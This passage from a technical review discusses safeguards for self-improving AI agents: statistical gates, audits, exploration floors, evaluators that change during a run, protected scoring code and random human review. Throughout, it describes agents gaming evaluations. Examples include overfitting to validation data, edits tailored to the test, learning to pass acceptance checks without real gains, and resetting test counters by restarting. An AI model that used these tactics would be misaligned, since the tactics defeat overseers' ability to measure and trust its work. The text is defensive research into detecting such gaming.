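Telling agents that a held-out test exists can also help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to analyse recorded recitations. They stopped literally memorising the visible data after one paragraph disclosed the test, though they still differed in how well their programs handled rare events.

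### A lifetime limit on mistakes

The PACE gate limits the chance of accepting each useless edit, but over a long run those chances add up. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set one limit for the agent's whole life. If the total is δ, edit number k may use

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

The error rates allowed for the tests never add up to more than δ, however many edits the agent tries. If δ is 5 percent, the first test may err 2.5 percent of the time, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. For each test, the system freezes the candidate before collecting new data.

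In a demonstration, the proposer lowered the learning rate of an image classifier partway through training. The new version gained 11.7 points on development images. In 25,000 fresh comparisons, the new version alone was right 3,941 times and the old version alone 954 times, so the gate accepted the change. The next proposal gained 0.4 points on the development images but lost the fresh comparison 401 to 405, so the gate rejected it.

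Wu and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted a method of numerical integration. In 76.5 percent of runs, a quick screen on eight problems accepted at least one edit that brought no improvement. The full gate accepted none, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but the gate needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A separate 5 percent test for each edit, with no lifetime limit, did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. On a stricter version of the problem, the quick screen made no mistakes, so the full gate's extra evaluations brought no benefit.

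In noisier simulations, the lifetime limit reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4 percent to 0.2 percent or less. It also rejected more good edits, and final performance was slightly worse. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of edits with no effect, which did almost no harm to an ordinary agent. An agent that learns which edits get accepted would count each of them as a success, so it might benefit more from the limit, but these simulations didn't include such an agent.

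Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the lifetime limit to a test set that the loop reuses. Their proposer sees only the gate's decisions, so its proposals can depend on the test data only through the history of those decisions. The gate divides its error allowance among all the histories that could have occurred. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison may use

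δ = α / (t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1))

where α is the limit for the whole run and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to arrange p acceptances among the earlier rounds.

This allowance shrinks quickly. With α at 5 percent, one candidate per round, and a gate that uses half of each allowance on the test itself, an edit passes in the first round if the new version does better on all of 8 tasks on which the two versions differ. In round 100, after five acceptances, it has to do better on 51 such tasks and worse on none, which is impossible for an agent with 40 tasks.

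The method works better with a lot of data. Sun and colleagues had a language model spend 200 rounds adjusting a program that classifies types of forest, with test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. None of the method's acceptances were false, compared with as much as 20.7 percent of acceptances with other gates. Its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best rival's.

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional significance test and adds checks that are easy to overlook. It discards results corrupted by a crashed test environment. It also requires each edit to send a signal when its code runs, and rejects edits that never run. This would catch the skills that agents write and then never load. But because the edit itself sends the signal, the check shows only that the code ran, and the code may still have had no effect.

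Removing the significance test on Terminal-Bench left the final agent's score unchanged, but it let two edits whose gains were indistinguishable from noise into the archive, where later edits could build on them. The search also cost more, because lucky scores were mistaken for progress and it ran to its limit of 20 rounds instead of stopping at 10.

Luo and colleagues report gains of 5.1 to 15.4 points on all seven benchmarks they tried, though the smallest could be noise. They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has no such test. On one coding benchmark, it chose a version that had scored 73.3 percent on 15 tasks but scored 53.3 percent when they tested it again. Their system's advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine may come partly from the model that wrote its edits. Their system used Claude Opus 4.8, while the Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have used the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

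Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical gate can correct a test that measures the wrong thing. In the three-type example, a strict gate might cut the acceptance rate of neutral edits from 30 to 5 percent. Test-specific edits would still pass 60 percent of the time because they do raise the score. After one update, the gain per proposal would be −0.04, slightly worse than the −0.03 with the original gate, because some proposals that would have been neutral edits would be test-specific ones instead.

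### Credit for audited gain

Developers can audit a random sample of accepted edits on fresh tasks that resemble users' work, then credit the proposer for each edit type's average audited gain instead of for acceptance. Rejected proposals count as zero, since most attempts at a rarely accepted type are wasted.

If audits of the three types were exact and the learner gave no credit for gains of zero or less, useful edits would dominate the proposals after a single update. The gain per proposal would rise from +0.09 to +0.20, but the acceptance rate would fall from 21 to 10 percent. A team that tracked only the acceptance rate would conclude that the agent had got worse.

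Real audits are noisy. If the results for one edit type have a standard deviation of 2 points, estimating the average to within half a point at 95 percent confidence takes

(1.96 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 62 audits

for that type alone. Useful edits pass only a tenth of the time, so the agent would have to propose about 620 of them to supply 62. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine makes 80 edits of all types.

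A standard deviation of 2 points also requires large audits. If an edit changes the result on a fifth of tasks, chance alone gives an audit of n tasks a standard deviation of about √(0.2/n), which is 2 points when n is 500. Sixty-two audits of that size take 31,000 task runs. At the $6.00 per 50 tasks that Fu and colleagues quoted, those runs cost about $3,700 for each edit type, not counting runs of the unedited agent. Smaller audits don't save money, because their results vary more and the developers need more of them.

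A rougher estimate is often good enough. A margin of one point takes 16 audits, about a quarter as many as the more precise estimate, and easily distinguishes useful edits (+2) from neutral ones (0). It can't distinguish neutral edits from test-specific ones (−0.5), but the agent should avoid both.

The closest evidence that this works comes from program repair. Prophet learned from human programmers' fixes and picked correct patches more often than a random order did. Its designers could use existing fixes, but developers of self-modifying agents would have to pay for most of their audits.

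An audit also has to separate the effect of each edit. In AIDE², one rewrite may change the search method, the prompts and the memory together, so its grade can't show which change helped. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that changes one component at a time and tests the old and new versions on the same tasks. This makes it much clearer which edits help, but edits that only work in combination will look useless. Judging an edit by the later agents descended from it, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, can reward an edit whose benefit comes later, but it needs many more results.

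If the proposer sees every audit result, the audit tasks become another test set for it to adapt to. Developers can limit this by replacing the tasks, or by releasing only the average result for each edit type and doing so infrequently.

Bertran and colleagues tested a way to check a suspicious gain using fewer resources. One model compresses a winning strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent with no access to the validation data tries to reproduce the result from that prompt. It can usually reproduce real improvements, because a few words about the method are enough, but it cannot reproduce gains that came from memorised details of the data.

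To test the method, the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score regardless of the consequences. The agents overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The method caught all 38 and wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the others. It would not expose a trick that is short to describe, such as writing static values into spreadsheets, because a fresh agent could easily reproduce the gain.

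### Exploration floors and resets

An exploration floor reserves a minimum share of proposals for each edit type, regardless of its acceptance record. The floor does not prevent drift. In the three-type example, adaptive pursuit with a 10 percent floor still ended at a gain of −0.22 per proposal. But if developers then repair the gate so that neutral and test-specific edits pass only 5 percent of the time, four updates in proportion to acceptance raise useful edits from 10 to 64 percent of proposals. Without a floor, a long period of drift could prevent this recovery by leaving no useful proposals for the repaired gate to accept.

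A floor reduces the gain when the credit is sound. With audited credit, the same 10 percent floor lowers the gain from +0.20 to +0.13, because a fifth of the proposals still go to types that don't help. A 2 percent floor would bring the gain back up to about +0.19, but in a run of 80 edits each neglected type would get fewer than two tries.

A floor also requires a list of edit types, which agents that invent their own edits don't have. HarnessBank creates one by sorting edits by the component they change (prompts, knowledge, running code or settings) and the failure they address. Its archive keeps the best harness in each category, so a good rewrite of the control code can survive even if prompt edits currently score higher. On most benchmarks, the winning harness combined edits from more than one category. The archive preserves edits but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep trying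 each type, because every round starts from the best harness overall.

The AIDE² loop added a similar mechanism to its research agent without being told to. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", using the upper-confidence-bound rule. In 30 percent of steps it instead picks a strategy at random, favoring those that have scored well. Every five steps it also develops its best solution under a different strategy. The agent uses these strategies to write code for its tasks, not to edit itself, but a proposer could use the same rule.

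A cruder method is a reset, in which the developers delete the record of past edits or restore the proposer's earlier weights, and let it learn again. In the original three-type example, the gain per proposal is +0.09 in the first round and −0.03 in the second, so resetting after every second round keeps the average at +0.03. This is better than letting the drift continue but worse than never learning. If the gate is sound, regular resets would discard useful things the proposer had learned.

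Developers may find it useful to run a copy of the proposing agent with its record of past acceptances erased. If the copy writes a tenth of the edits, developers can compare the audited gains from its edits with those from the original agent's edits. If the original's edits are accepted more often but bring no larger audited gains, it has probably learned to pass the acceptance check without making better edits.

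Neither kind of reset removes edits the gate has already accepted, and restoring an old version of the agent can't undo everything the newer one did. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that rollback covers only the effects it was designed to reverse. It recommends spending limits and separate authorisation for actions with serious consequences, since restoring old code will not recover a payment.

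### Evaluators that change during the run

If an evaluator never changes, a proposer has longer to learn its weaknesses. But an evaluator that changes freely may become more lenient, and its old and new scores are no longer comparable. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can replace its measure of success only after proving that the new measure is better by the standards of the old one. That rule offers little protection if the old standards were wrong.

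*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses outside evidence to compare reviewers. The system evolves agents together with the reviewers that judge them, such as agents that write scientific papers and reviewers that assess those papers. One reviewer stays frozen for a period called an epoch. At the end of the epoch, new reviewers compete with it on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. For papers, the labels are real accept and reject decisions.

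If a reviewer judges S anchor examples correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

A reviewer's score is a cautious estimate of its accuracy. A reviewer that is right on 45 of 50 examples scores 0.80, while one that is right on 9 of 10 scores 0.64, although both are right 90 percent of the time. If the old and new reviewers tie, the old one stays. If the old one loses, the system erases every score that depended on it and judges old agents again only when the search returns to them. The checkpoints come at 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which keeps the total number of repeated judgements below twice the evaluation budget.

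When the reviewer never changed, the writer ended with all 75 of its validation papers accepted, although only 50 percent of the human papers in the data were accepted. When the reviewer did change, the writer's acceptance rate was still about 90 percent. Each run used its own reviewer, so these figures can't show which writer was better, but they suggest that changing the reviewer slowed the writer's adaptation without stopping it.

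The comparison is firmer for coding, because tests can check the final programs. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the best coder from the system with changing reviewers solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1 percent), compared with 21 (75.0 percent) for a search with a fixed evaluator, a difference of only two tasks. On 166 Polyglot tasks, the scores were 71.7 and 69.9 percent, a difference of three tasks. On DeepSWE, the search with changing reviewers used 37 percent more tokens to find its best coder, although the fixed-evaluator search found nothing better when it ran for longer.

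The method worked well against one bias, the reviewer's tendency to favor AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45 percent of human papers but between 64 and 86 percent of AI-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of human papers and about 30 percent of those by the system's own best writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 percent, down from 84 percent before this step. The reward treats every paper in the collection as bad, so it also penalizes a reviewer for accepting good ones.

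Iacob and colleagues warn that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased, and conference decisions are noisy. Even a good anchor can't reveal faults that appear only in the agents' own work, so the researchers needed the extra collection of AI papers. Noise in the comparison can also let a worse evaluator replace a better one. If each accuracy estimate may be off by up to 3 points, the new evaluator can be up to 6 points less accurate than the old one.

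### Longer tests and protected scoring code

A test with a longer time limit can reveal losses like those in Moser and colleagues' chain of programs, but it takes more machine time. Forty tasks can take 40 hours with a limit of one hour each, compared with 40 minutes with a limit of one minute each.

Developers don't need to run this test on every edit. A single long test comparing the current agent with the original one can measure the combined loss from all the edits in between. Developers can then test the version halfway along the lineage and keep halving the interval to find where the score fell. In a lineage of 100 accepted edits, this takes about seven more long tests if the system kept every version and the score fell only once. Running long tests at random times makes it harder for an agent to anticipate them and behave differently.

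These checks are reliable only if the agent can't alter them. HarnessBank puts the evaluation and record-keeping code in a core that edits can't change, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine fixes its scoring code while letting agents rewrite almost everything else. Wu and colleagues add that the protected part must include the count of past tests, because an agent that could reset the count by restarting would get its whole error allowance back.

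The test data need the same protection. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and let agents reach them only through a program that returned a score or a single bit. Protecting code also prevents the agent from improving it, even when it is faulty. AIDE²'s patch to the broken scorer was a real repair, but with stricter protection, a person would have had to notice the fault and fix it.

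Scoring code that the agent cannot edit can still read false information, as the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. The scoring code therefore has to measure the agent's results directly, for example by running the agent's program on hidden inputs.

### Human review of a random sample

People can recognise problems that no test covers, but they can't read every edit. Reviewing a random sample lets them estimate how many accepted edits are bad. Reviewing only the edits that look suspicious can't provide this estimate, because the other edits go unchecked. It still helps to have model auditors read every edit and pass their findings to people. The best auditors find most planted tampering, though they also flag some harmless edits.

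If a tenth of accepted edits are harmful, 30 random reviews have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful edits, the chance of finding one falls to 79 percent. If a problem affects only one edit in a hundred, 30 reviews have a 26 percent chance of including an example, and the reviewer could still miss it. Random review is therefore a good way to detect the common bad habits that drift produces, but it is unlikely to catch a single dangerous edit.

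The estimate is also rough. If 3 of 30 edits are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. A proposer that learned from one such batch could easily draw the wrong conclusion about an edit type, so the credit for that type should change only after several batches.

Reviewers also make mistakes, as when METR's maintainers rejected human patches that their projects had already merged. Developers can measure such errors by mixing edits of known quality into the sample. They can also ask reviewers to judge the code before reading the agent's explanation, so that an agent gains less from learning to write persuasive explanations.
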